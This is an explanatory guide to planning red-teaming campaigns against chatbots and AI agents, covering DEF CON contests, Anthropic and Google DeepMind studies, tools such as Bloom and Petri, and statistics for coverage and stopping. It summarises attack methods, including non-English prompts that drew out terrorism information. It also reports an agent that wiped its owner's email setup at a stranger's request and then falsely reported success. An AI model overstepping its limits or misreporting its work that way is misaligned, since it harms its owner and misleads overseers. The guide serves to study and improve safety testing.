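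Testers who attack a system on a subject that affects them personally may find the work much harder. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on 20 people who tried to draw out the kinds of stereotypes that others apply to them. In 45-minute sessions, they made 82 attempts, and 52 succeeded. Their average workload scores were 8.4 for effort and 5.75 for frustration, compared with 4.05 for physical demand, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. Organisers have good reason to recruit such testers, because they can recognise harms that others would miss, but should plan shorter sessions and more support.

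### Keeping records

At DEF CON 2024, the software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not make the model look worse by reporting only the attempts that worked. Judges could also use the records to check claims, and in several cases they found that a report's argument did not match its own data. McGregor and colleagues say the most useful addition would have been a button for testers to label each reply, for example as safe or unsafe, while they worked.

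Organisers also need to record the exact set-up of the system. The OLMo contest paired the language model with a second model, WildGuard, that was supposed to block harmful exchanges. While reading reports, the judges discovered that the pairing was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, when it should have inserted a refusal itself. Many of the reported failures therefore reflected this set-up.

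Testers need to check more than transcripts when they test AI agents, which can act as well as write. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task but the computer's files or accounts showed otherwise. Someone reading only the conversation would have counted these as successes. The researchers also published the full chat logs and described some of the attacks that failed.

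### Sorting the finds

Anthropic decided on categories only after collecting the attacks. The researchers drew up 20 topic labels from two published lists of harms, technology companies' moderation rules, and the 100 most harmful conversations in their own data. Reviewers then read a random sample of 1,000 attacks and gave each up to two labels. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying came up most often. Reviewers also labeled many attacks "Other."

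This suggests that a complete list of failures is hard to write in advance. Anthropic's researchers had read many of the attacks before they wrote their labels, and the labels still did not cover the data. A list written before any testing would probably leave out more. Someone has to read the "Other" attacks to work out how many categories are missing, because some of them may have fitted an existing label that was too vague for reviewers to recognise.

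Testers produced attacks labelled "Other" only because they could attack anything they liked. If Anthropic had told them to work through the 20 topics, every attack would have fitted a label and the list would have looked complete. But an "Other" label can hold only what somebody tried, so it did not show that attacks on code were missing. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a fixed list with free exploration, so that testers cover the known harms and can still add new ones to the list.

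Software can help with the sorting. The researchers converted each conversation into numbers that represent its meaning, then used those numbers to draw a map with similar conversations close together. They found a cluster of 916 attempts to extract personal information and smaller clusters about animal abuse and subtle misinformation. People still had to read and name the clusters.

### Two contests at DEF CON

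The two DEF CON contests differed in what they asked participants to find. In 2023, the organisers set 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make an arithmetic mistake. The targets were therefore structured, but participants could use almost any tactic to reach them. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of the initial data, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702.

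The summary gives the acceptance rate as 45.39 per cent, but 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384 is 42.3 per cent. The higher figure would make sense if graders had left about 430 submissions unjudged. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives 2,702 as the total number of submissions, which would mean that every submission was accepted.

Points and difficulty shaped which challenges participants chose. KQED reported that false claims about a political figure earned 20 points and bias against a group of people earned 50. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations and the arithmetic challenge 1,668. Only 191 dealt with "overcorrection", in which a model treats a majority and a minority group inconsistently. AI Village says a single message could be enough for the credit card and arithmetic challenges on every model, so they may have been popular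 because people like challenges they can finish. The number of conversations on a topic is a poor measure of how weak the models are on it.

AI Village advises future organisers to limit the number of messages in the easier challenges. A participant with 12 messages in one conversation can keep pushing until the model complies, whereas one who must start a new conversation for each message has to think of 12 different approaches. This is good advice for anyone who wants variety, but it would exclude slow attacks like the one in the nurse and blood thinner example. Grading also takes more people than organisers might expect. A trial at Howard University needed about one grader for every five participants, and the AI Village organiser who graded there lacked the cultural background to judge some submissions.

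The 2024 contest replaced the list of challenges with a single document, OLMo's model card, which described what the model was supposed to do and how well. Participants could report anything that contradicted the card or should have been in it. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. For each report, the judges considered whether the flaw was important, supported by the evidence and a violation of the documentation. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. To save time, the judges began with quick checks, and most reports failed at that stage.

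Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how he began with jailbreaks and then realised that the real target was the card. The card did not cover legal advice, so he asked the model to summarise laws that did not exist, and it invented their contents. He submitted eight prompts that usually worked, with statistics for each. The judges asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more. The organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the card.

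AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* concludes that the 2023 format did not uncover unknown flaws, while the more exploratory 2024 format produced novel ones. This is weak evidence for letting testers choose their targets, because the two contests also used different models, prizes and standards of evidence, and AI Village made the comparison while recruiting for a third event. Whether a flaw is novel also depends on what it is compared with. Shea-Blymyer's 2024 finding was not in OLMo's model card, but getting a model to invent a US law had been one of the 21 challenges in 2023.

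The same question applies to the in-person event that drew its testers from the 2024 online contest. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the testers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The organisers never published the results, so outsiders cannot check what the 139 were new relative to, or how many were variations on one another.

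### A failure missing from the usual lists

Shapira and colleagues ran an open-ended campaign on AI agents in early 2026. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, a chat account and control of its own virtual computer. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents, some innocently and some trying to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up 11 case studies. In one, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person.

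The first case study describes a failure that a list of harmful topics would probably not include. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. The researcher kept pressing, and the agent eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked for confirmation and went ahead. It lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then found the email still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the software by hand.

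The agent caused harm by destroying the owner's property at a stranger's request and reporting success, even though the destruction did not achieve its purpose. Nothing the agent wrote was offensive or dangerous in itself. To find this failure, a tester would need a realistic set-up, several people and some persistence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that red-teaming is particularly difficult when several agents interact.

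Another case study shows how much a test result can depend on wording. An agent refused to give out a social security number in an email, but when the tester asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The agent would have passed a fixed test item consisting only of the first request. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often any of these failures occurs.

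### Deciding when to stop

Testers can always think of another attack, so an open-ended campaign has no natural end. Organisers who only want to show that a failure is possible can stop once they have reproduced it. Those who want coverage need some sign that more testing would find little new.

A discovery curve gives a first impression of how often a campaign is still finding new types of attack. The organisers sort successful attacks into types and plot the number of different types against the number of successes. The curve usually rises quickly at first and flattens as repeats become more common. Its slope at any point is the chance that the next success will be of a new type.

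I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate that chance while working on German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes it as the fraction of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If n is the number of classified successes and N₁ is the number of types seen once, then

chance that the next success is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n.

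Suppose the health service runs open evenings for several weeks and collects 1,000 dangerous replies. Its staff sort them into types and find 25 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next dangerous reply will be of a new type is 25/1,000, or 2.5 per cent, so the next 40 should include about one new type. The total number of types found so far does not affect the estimate.

To see why this works, suppose one of the 1,000 replies is picked at random and set aside. If its type was seen only once, it would be new to someone who had read the other 999. This is true of 25 replies, so the chance is 2.5 per cent. The next reply is in almost the same position, except that it follows 1,000 replies instead of 999. This difference causes a small bias, which falls in proportion to 1/n, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017).

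The estimate is still uncertain. A count of 25 rare events could easily have been 15 or 35 by chance, which gives a rough range of 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a more cautious result that holds however common or rare the types are. The true chance of a new type varies between campaigns of n successes, and the probability that it exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With 1,000 successes, the probability that it exceeds its average by 5.5 percentage points or more is at most 5 per cent.

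Dividing by all attempts instead of successes gives the chance that the next attempt finds a new type, which can be used to estimate the cost of finding one. If the 1,000 successes took 5,000 attempts, that chance is 25/5,000, or one in 200. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 38,961 attacks, or about $1.54 each. At that price, the next new type would cost about $300 in testers' pay, though engineering and computing raised Anthropic's total bill at least tenfold. The health service could decide before the campaign how much a new type is worth and stop when the expected cost exceeds that amount.

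The result also depends on how staff sort and count, as this table shows.

| What happens | Successes | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the original count | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| One tester adds 500 successes of a known type with a template | 1,500 | 25 | 1.7% |
| Staff put ten of the one-off types together under "Other" | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Staff divide dosage errors by drug, which creates 30 more one-off types | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

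The chatbot is the same in every row, so staff should fix the level of detail and break up any "Other" pile before they start counting.

The formula assumes that each success is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Prolific testers break this assumption because their successes resemble one another. If most of the 1,000 replies came from a few people, the 2.5 per cent is the chance of a surprise from those people, and we can infer little from it about anyone else. Counting each type only once per tester, and then looking at how many types only one tester found, partly corrects for this. No version of the calculation can detect attacks that the whole group never tries. Anthropic's data could have given an estimate close to zero and still contained no attacks on code.

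*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* considers several sources of finds, each with its own distribution. Its method estimates the chance that each source will produce something new and uses the estimates to choose the next source. The health service could do the same with nurses, carers and teenagers by making a separate estimate for each group and giving the next evening to the group with the highest. Each group would need enough successes for its estimate to be meaningful.

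The assumption also fails when the system changes. Shapira and colleagues upgraded the agents' software partway through their two weeks, and the agents could rewrite their own instructions throughout. At DEF CON 2024, the system stayed much the same, but the judges changed which attacks earned money, which can shift the mix of failures people find just as much. After any such change, organisers should start a new count. If they need to fix a dangerous failure at once, they can update the public product and leave the test copy unchanged until the campaign ends.

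Even a sound estimate counts all new types of failure equally, however serious they are. A 2.5 per cent chance of finding another way to make the chatbot rude is a good reason to stop, but the same chance of finding another way to obtain a fatal dose is probably a reason to continue. Before deciding whether to stop, the health service could run the calculation for serious failures alone and hold a last session with testers who have never seen the chatbot.

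## Running a campaign from a specification

Organisers who work from a specification sort failures into categories before anyone attacks, and decide how many attacks each category will get. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a large campaign of this kind at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by picking values at random from several lists.

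### Turning a policy into testable rules

Companies write safety policies to cover many situations at once, so a single sentence may contain several prohibitions. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, use a language model to split policies into rules with one prohibition each. "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules, for example. The model then rewrites each rule as a logical formula:

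for all x, y, …: conditions(x, y, …) ⟹ violation of rule Rᵢ.

The conditions list the people and objects involved and the forbidden action. Most organisers don't need the notation, but they can check whether their own rules include these details. For example, the health service's ban on "unsafe medical advice" names no action that a tester could try to provoke, so the service could replace it with "The chatbot must not endorse a dose above the listed maximum for that patient".

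Because each test keeps a link to its rule, organisers can calculate what Lu and colleagues call policy clause coverage, the percentage of rules for which the software has produced at least one violating request. This helps organisers find rules that everyone forgot, but it doesn't show how well each rule is tested, because a single weak request is enough for a rule to count as covered.

Measures of coverage based on meaning have a different weakness, which is that the result depends on how close two prompts must be to count as a match, so a figure means little without that cut-off. Lu and colleagues also measured the share of prompts in existing benchmarks that had a close match among their own, giving more weight to unusual prompts. For AIR-Bench, the share was 29 per cent with a strict definition of "close" and 95 per cent with a loose one. For SOS-Bench, it rose from 9 to 95 per cent.

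The rules in STAR came from a company's content policy. Weidinger and colleagues reworded them for the testers, who could also open a list of common questions about each one. Rewording carries a risk because testers attack the new version while the company enforces the old one. Someone who knows the policy well should check that both versions forbid the same things.

### Choosing what to vary

STAR's instructions had up to five parameters:

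| Parameter | Possible values | Who chose the value |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Rules from the content policy | The program |
| Level of adversariality | Low, medium or high | The program |
| Use case | Searching for information, entertainment and others | The program |
| Topic | Anything | The tester, before starting |
| Demographic group | Four race labels, three gender labels and eight combinations of the two | The program, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes only |

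One sheet asked the tester to break a rule about access to physically harmful goods and services. The tester had to be highly adversarial, for example by begging, threatening or tricking the chatbot, while pretending to use it to learn about something. The tester chose the topic and could ask for a random suggestion if they had no ideas.

The level of adversariality is a parameter worth copying. If the health service's chatbot recommends an overdose only after 15 messages of threats, its developers have a different problem than if it does so when a polite user asks an ordinary question. A parameter belongs on the sheet if its results could change what the developers do next. For the health service, such parameters might include the patient's age and whether the user is asking for themselves or someone else.

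Deciding how precisely to word the target is harder. Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named instructions for making a particular poison. A second model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions, and software refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

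The least and most detailed versions of the instructions both had higher success rates than the middle one. Success rates were also higher when the instructions gave examples, and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were language models, so human testers may respond differently. A higher success rate also doesn't prove that the instructions are better, because an attacker given a strict definition may have a harder task than one who can count any bad reply. Organisers who want to count a particular kind of failure still need to define that kind.

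### Assigning testers and filling the cells

Statisticians call each combination of parameter values a cell. In STAR, each tester held about 37 conversations on average, and the random instructions spread these over many cells, which matters because testers differ in skill. If the health service gave all its dosage attacks to one group and all its chest pain attacks to another, it couldn't tell whether the chatbot was weaker on dosage or the first group was better at attacking.

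For each demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues also assigned half of the attacks to testers who belonged to it and half to testers who didn't, expecting members to know the relevant stereotypes better. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of conversations and non-members in 29 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Matching testers to groups did, however, affect how people rated the replies.

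After each conversation, testers recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule and whether it had broken any other. Scoring only the assigned rule would have missed some failures. Among testers who belonged to the targeted group, the success rate was 26 per cent for the assigned rule and 41 per cent when any broken rule counted.

The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. STAR normally required raters to belong to the group under attack, and the researchers could not recruit enough raters from these three groups. Only 1.9 per cent of the 313 participants, or about six people, identified as non-binary. Organisers should therefore recruit for the rarest group first and keep a running count of rated conversations in each cell, because a conversation doesn't count towards a cell if nobody is qualified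 to rate it.

A cell can also end up empty because testers opt out. STAR allowed testers to decline tasks, as any campaign should, but they may decline the most unpleasant combinations most often. The organisers should record which sheets testers decline and offer them to others.

### Why random combinations make an experiment

A campaign that combines parameter values at random is a factorial experiment, one that varies several factors at once. Each conversation provides evidence about every parameter. A single attack on the dosage rule, made politely by someone posing as a carer, counts towards the failure rates for dosage, politeness and carers. Testing these in three separate campaigns would take three conversations to get as much evidence. Because the program chooses the values, testers cannot concentrate their efforts on the rule they find easiest to break.

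Random combination can also reveal failures that depend on two factors together. Suppose the health service runs 400 conversations about doses, 100 in each cell, with these invented failure rates:

| | Patient is an adult | Patient is a child | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for themselves | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| User asks for someone else | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| All users | 30% | 30% | 30% |

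A parent who asks about a child is twice as likely to receive dangerous advice as someone who asks about another adult. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Someone who looked at either factor alone would conclude that it makes no difference, because the rate is 30 per cent for both adults and children, and for both kinds of user.

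Weidinger and colleagues found an interaction between race and gender. They first fitted a statistical model that predicted failures from the two labels separately, then added terms for their combinations. The extra terms improved the fit for hate speech (p = 0.004) and for stereotypes (p = 0.016). A p-value of 0.004 means that if combinations made no difference, an improvement at least this large would occur about four times in 1,000. No single race or gender label had a significantly higher failure rate, but the chatbot was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-white women, though not all. Testing race and gender in separate rounds could not have shown this.

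It is less certain which groups were worst affected, because that part of the analysis was exploratory. Members of the targeted group rated most of the conversations, so a difference between Black women and white men, for example, could partly reflect raters' different standards. The p-values may also be too small if the analysis treated conversations by the same tester as independent. The result is still good evidence that organisers should test combinations.

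### Working out a budget

The number of cells grows quickly. A hypothetical campaign with 10 rules, 3 levels of adversariality and 6 use cases would have 10 × 3 × 6 = 180 cells. If it had as many conversations as STAR (8,360), there would be about 46 per cell.

The usual approximation for the margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the failure rate and n the number of conversations. For a failure rate of 30 per cent, the margins are:

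| Rate to estimate | Number of groups | Conversations in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level of adversariality | 3 | 2,787 | ±1.7 points |
| One use case | 6 | 1,393 | ±2.4 points |
| One rule | 10 | 836 | ±3.1 points |
| One rule at one level | 30 | 279 | ±5.4 points |
| One rule in one use case | 60 | 139 | ±7.6 points |
| One full cell | 180 | 46 | ±13.2 points |

This campaign could rank the rules fairly well, but its estimates for individual cells would be imprecise. A cell with a measured rate of 30 per cent could have a true rate as low as 17 or as high as 43 per cent. Of 180 such intervals, about nine would miss the true rate by chance. The cell with the highest measured rate is therefore likely to look worse than it is, and the organisers should test it again before reporting it as the chatbot's weakest point.

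A margin of error of ±5 points in every cell would require about 323 conversations per cell, or 58,000 in total. STAR's testers spent 1,614 hours on 8,360 conversations, nearly 12 minutes each, and rating took another 1,622 hours. At that pace, testing and rating 58,000 conversations would take about 22,000 hours of paid work.

The organisers should decide which comparisons they need before they add parameters. Weidinger and colleagues point out that if every combination of values needs its own reliable rate, the sample must grow with the product of the numbers of values. A parameter that probably doesn't interact with the others requires almost no extra conversations. Adding the patient's language, with five values, would cut the average cell from 46 conversations to nine, but each rule would still have 836. Measuring an interaction takes more conversations. An interaction is a difference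 between two differences, so it involves four cells and its margin of error is twice that of a single cell. Measuring it as precisely as a single cell would take four times as many conversations in each of the four cells.

These margins assume independent conversations. If conversations by the same tester are correlated, the margins widen by an amount that depends on how testers are assigned, and the design effect from the discussion of clean results can be used to calculate it. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 and each tester holds 37 conversations. If each tester covers all ten rules, with about 3.7 conversations per rule, the design effect is 1.27 and the margin for a rule grows from 3.1 to 3.5 points. If each tester works on only one rule, the staff and cost are the same, but the design effect is 4.6 and the margin is 6.7 points.

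Drawing each combination independently also leaves some cells with too few conversations. With an average of 46 per cell, some cells would get about 30 by chance and others more than 60. A simple remedy is to shuffle a list of all 180 combinations, assign them in order, and shuffle again when the list runs out. No two cells then differ by more than one assigned conversation.

### Generating tests by machine

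A program that can write instruction sheets for people can also write them for a language model. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for doing this at Google. The developers first used a model to list harmful activities, formats such as press releases, and places. They could then edit the lists and set how many prompts they wanted of each kind. For each harmful activity, the software picked formats and places at random and asked the model to write a matching prompt. Each prompt kept its labels, so the developers could count the prompts of each kind.

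The demonstration produced 3,269 prompts for an imaginary writing tool with users around the world. The researchers judged 92.5 per cent of a sample of 120 to be good test prompts. Place names appeared about 25 times as often in these prompts as in the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers. But nobody had asked them to mention places, so the comparison mainly shows that an old set of attacks may not suit a new product.

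The counts were also uneven. Five regions, including Micronesia, accounted for 53.4 per cent of all mentions of regions. How-to guides made up 5 per cent of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared only once each. Radharapu and colleagues had deliberately left the model's lists unedited. A team with a real product would have to decide how much coverage a region such as Micronesia needs.

Later systems write whole scenarios and often score the replies too. *SpecEval* (2025) starts from a developer's published specification of how its models should behave. For each statement in the specification, one model writes test prompts and rates from 1 to 5 how well they test that statement, and people check a small subset. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on machine-written scenarios, and people reviewed every one before use. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan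 claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. The test sends some follow-up messages only if the model has begun to give way, which saves effort but gives models that yield a longer test than those that don't.

#### Bloom

Bloom is a free tool for measuring one behaviour at a time. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

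1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. It invents scenarios that might draw out the behaviour, including the user, the setting and any tools.
3. A model plays the user and simulates the tools in a conversation with the target.
4. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

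The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues tested four behaviours on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. One of the behaviours was "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's false beliefs, such as a belief in telepathy with a pet. Designing and generating all four evaluations took a few days.

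To check that Bloom could detect a known behaviour, its developers secretly instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Kaur found that developers almost never report this kind of test on reference models. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

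The choice of model to play the user can change the results a lot. One of the ten odd behaviours was becoming more and more peppy during a conversation. The altered and ordinary models differed by about six points on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but by one point when GPT-5 played the user in the same scenarios. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was almost normal.

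Rankings were steadier, but they still depended on the settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how biased each was towards itself, then measured how well the rankings agreed when the settings changed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across different conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across different amounts of reasoning by the testing model. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting.

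For these reasons, Meridian Labs asks users in *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for Bloom's current version, to publish the full configuration with any result. Each run produces new scenarios, even with the same configuration. Bloom can also run fixed single-message tests, which are better for exact comparisons, but Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom when a test must change exactly one word or check whether code works.

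Meridian Labs' *Behaviors* recommends that a description go beyond a category name, state what an observer would see in the transcript, set any limits and list ways the behaviour might appear. This advice would also improve a sheet for human testers. The tool can also vary a scenario, for instance by adding emotional pressure or changing small details. In the documentation's example, five scenarios with two variations make 15 tests, because each scenario appears once in its basic form and once with each variation. No test combines the two variations, so this set cannot reveal an interaction between them. A full factorial design, which would include the combination, would need 20 tests.

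Variations also make a set look larger than it is. One Bloom setting produces 50 conversations from ten distinct scenarios and four slightly altered copies of each.

#### Petri

Petri is a more exploratory tool. A user gives an "auditor" model a short instruction, called a seed, and the auditor decides how to proceed, sometimes going back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

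Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came with 181 seeds. It reports that vague seeds led the auditor to invent unrealistic details, which could reveal to the target that it was in a test. Anthropic added names, places and background to the seeds, and used a second model to flag implausible messages. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 per cent. The more realistic scenarios also made the temptations harder to notice, and some models missed them. A lower rate of bad behaviour after such a change may therefore mean only that fewer models noticed the opportunity.

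Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's average score for deception depends on how many of the 181 seeds give it a reason to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary. The overall failure rate in any structured campaign likewise depends on how many items test each rule. If the health service doubles the number of sheets about its chatbot's weakest rule, the overall rate will rise even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Organisers who report an overall rate need to weight the rules by something meaningful, such as how often real users ask about each subject.

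Later in 2026, Anthropic integrated Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that Petri would be independent of any AI developer.

### Overloaded testers and restricted experts

Every parameter gives testers one more thing to remember, so Weidinger and colleagues used only five, and only two demographic labels per group, although they would have liked to include religion, age and disability. Software that generates prompts does not follow every instruction either. In the AART sample, 99.2 per cent of prompts dealt with the assigned activity and 96.7 per cent with the assigned region, but only 85 per cent used an assigned format sensibly.

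When testers ignore a parameter, they distort the results. If a third of testers forget to pose as carers, the "carer" cells will contain many ordinary conversations, and any difference between carers and patients will look smaller than it is. After the first day, the health service could read a random sample of transcripts and count how many follow each line of the sheet. It should probably remove any line that testers often forget.

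Experts may have the opposite problem. A pharmacist might know which drug combination the chatbot is likely to get wrong, but receive a sheet about something else. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts treat the parameters as starting points. That is sensible, but organisers should count these conversations separately, because the pharmacist's choices are no longer random and would distort the rates.

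### The test of NIST's risk categories

A specification also fails if testers can't tell what its categories mean. The October 2024 event that reportedly produced 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave was partly a test of this. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it with a US government partner, which The Decoder identifies as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, one of the event's two aims was to find out whether AI 600-1, NIST's list of risks from generative AI, was useful for red-teaming. Two teams attacked systems from four owners under six risk categories, then assessed how well the list had worked for each.

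The Decoder reports that some of the categories were too vague to be useful in practice. This is plausible but thinly supported, because The Decoder relies on a story in WIRED, and the organisers never released their own report, as a participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* calls popular lists of risks too general for most exercises, but it presents this as a criticism the event was meant to address, and it gives no results. NIST did publish a report on the wider pilot programme, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, which covers seven applications.

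The 139 attacks don't show whether the list is good either, because the skilled people who broke the systems might have found just as many without it. A better test would be to ask two people to sort the 139 attacks into the list's categories independently. Frequent disagreement would suggest that some categories are vague, and attacks that fit nowhere would suggest that some are missing.

A risk category needs more detail before testers can use it. For example, one risk the teams examined was unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools. A tester can't tell from that name whether a friendly reply counts, or how long the conversation has to be. A usable rule might say that the chatbot must not discourage a lonely user from seeing friends. Vague categories may have been hard to avoid because the systems at the event were so varied. *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's account, mentions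 ordinary chat, a tool that answers from documents and a video avatar generator. Any category broad enough to cover all three will probably need a separate rule for each.

### Failures outside the specification

Testers at the event also got Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups by writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, according to The Decoder. A specification with a clear rule about terrorism would miss this if language were not one of its parameters. STAR's testers would have missed it because they attacked only in English. They also couldn't upload documents, as users of many real systems can.

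More sheets of the same kind cannot fix this, because they would all lack the same parameter. The organisers could instead leave the rule and the tactics blank on one sheet in ten and let those testers attack however they like. In the 180-cell campaign, this would provide 836 free conversations and widen the margin for each rule only from 3.1 to 3.3 points. If several attacks in the free conversations succeed in a language that nobody had listed, the next specification can include that language.

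## What each design has found when compared

Researchers have rarely checked whether testers who can attack anything cover more ground than testers who follow instruction sheets. Most existing comparisons reuse data collected for another purpose. The campaigns they compare also differ in their systems, testers and dates, which makes it hard to attribute any result to the design alone.

### How much ground each campaign covered

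Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of their STAR conversations with those in three other sets: the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, the conversations from DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each set and grouped them into 20 clusters by meaning, using the same kind of map as Anthropic's researchers. They fixed the settings in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering map. Two reviewers then named the clusters independently and disagreed about only two.

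The percentages in this table are calculated from the published counts for each cluster.

| Set | Three largest clusters | Share in those three | Chance that two random conversations share a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medical topics | 56% | 14% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% | 12% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% | 10% |
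| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations; images and software; refusals | 55% | 14% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than detailed ones. Each campaign clustered in different areas, and the main difference was that STAR's were the ones its organisers had asked for. The counts broadly support this conclusion for Anthropic's campaign, which was only slightly more spread out than STAR.

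Of the three campaigns, DEF CON had the widest spread, but it is a poor example of open-ended testing because it gave contestants a list of 21 set challenges. That list probably explains the large clusters on personal data and mathematics. If so, the broadest campaign was one that specified many different targets and let contestants choose their tactics.

None of the campaigns closely matched the conversations that users flagged. Two clusters, one covering advice and recommendations and the other images and software, made up 44 per cent of the flagged conversations but only 100 of the 11,626 red-team conversations. The overlap between two sets can be measured by adding up the share they have in common in each cluster, so identical sets would score 100 per cent. Against the flagged conversations, DEF CON scores 45 per cent, STAR 31 per cent and Anthropic 30 per cent.

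Some of this mismatch is harmless. Users flag useless answers as well as dangerous ones, and someone who got the help they wanted with a crime would have no reason to flag the answer. But requests for ordinary advice are what a health service's chatbot will receive, and red-teamers may neglect them because they don't look like attacks.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets and did not run a controlled experiment. The chatbots' different writing styles may also have separated the sets on the map, even where the topics were similar. The map shows what testers tried, whether or not it worked, so a campaign could cover many clusters and still find few failures.

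### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A safety measure that works against a fixed set of prompts may do little against people. The systems tested in Anthropic's 2022 campaign included a plain language model given one example of a conversation and a model given 14 examples of an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. Earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the 14 examples were surprisingly effective at reducing toxic replies, especially in larger models. But human attackers did not find the model with 14 examples significantly harder to break than the plain one, which Ganguli and colleagues describe as inconsistent with their earlier results.

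Anthropic's random assignment of testers makes this comparison fairly strong. There were 5,152 attacks on the plain models and 21,957 on the ones with 14 examples, so a large difference would probably have shown up, though a small one could still exist. The scoring is weaker. Another model scored each conversation by its most harmful reply, but it had learned to judge harm only from attacks on the largest model with 14 examples, so it may have been less accurate on the plain models.

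The two results can also both be correct, because they measure different things. A fixed test usually estimates how often a given message gets a bad reply, while a human attacker needs only one bad reply in a whole conversation. Suppose the 14 examples halve the chance of a bad reply from 40 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's testers were asked to send about four messages and saw two replies to each, which gave them eight chances. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply would be

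1 − 0.6⁸ = 98 per cent without the examples, and

1 − 0.8⁸ = 83 per cent with them.

A safety measure that halves the failure rate for single replies lowers the failure rate for whole conversations by much less. Attackers who learn from each refusal would probably make that reduction even smaller.

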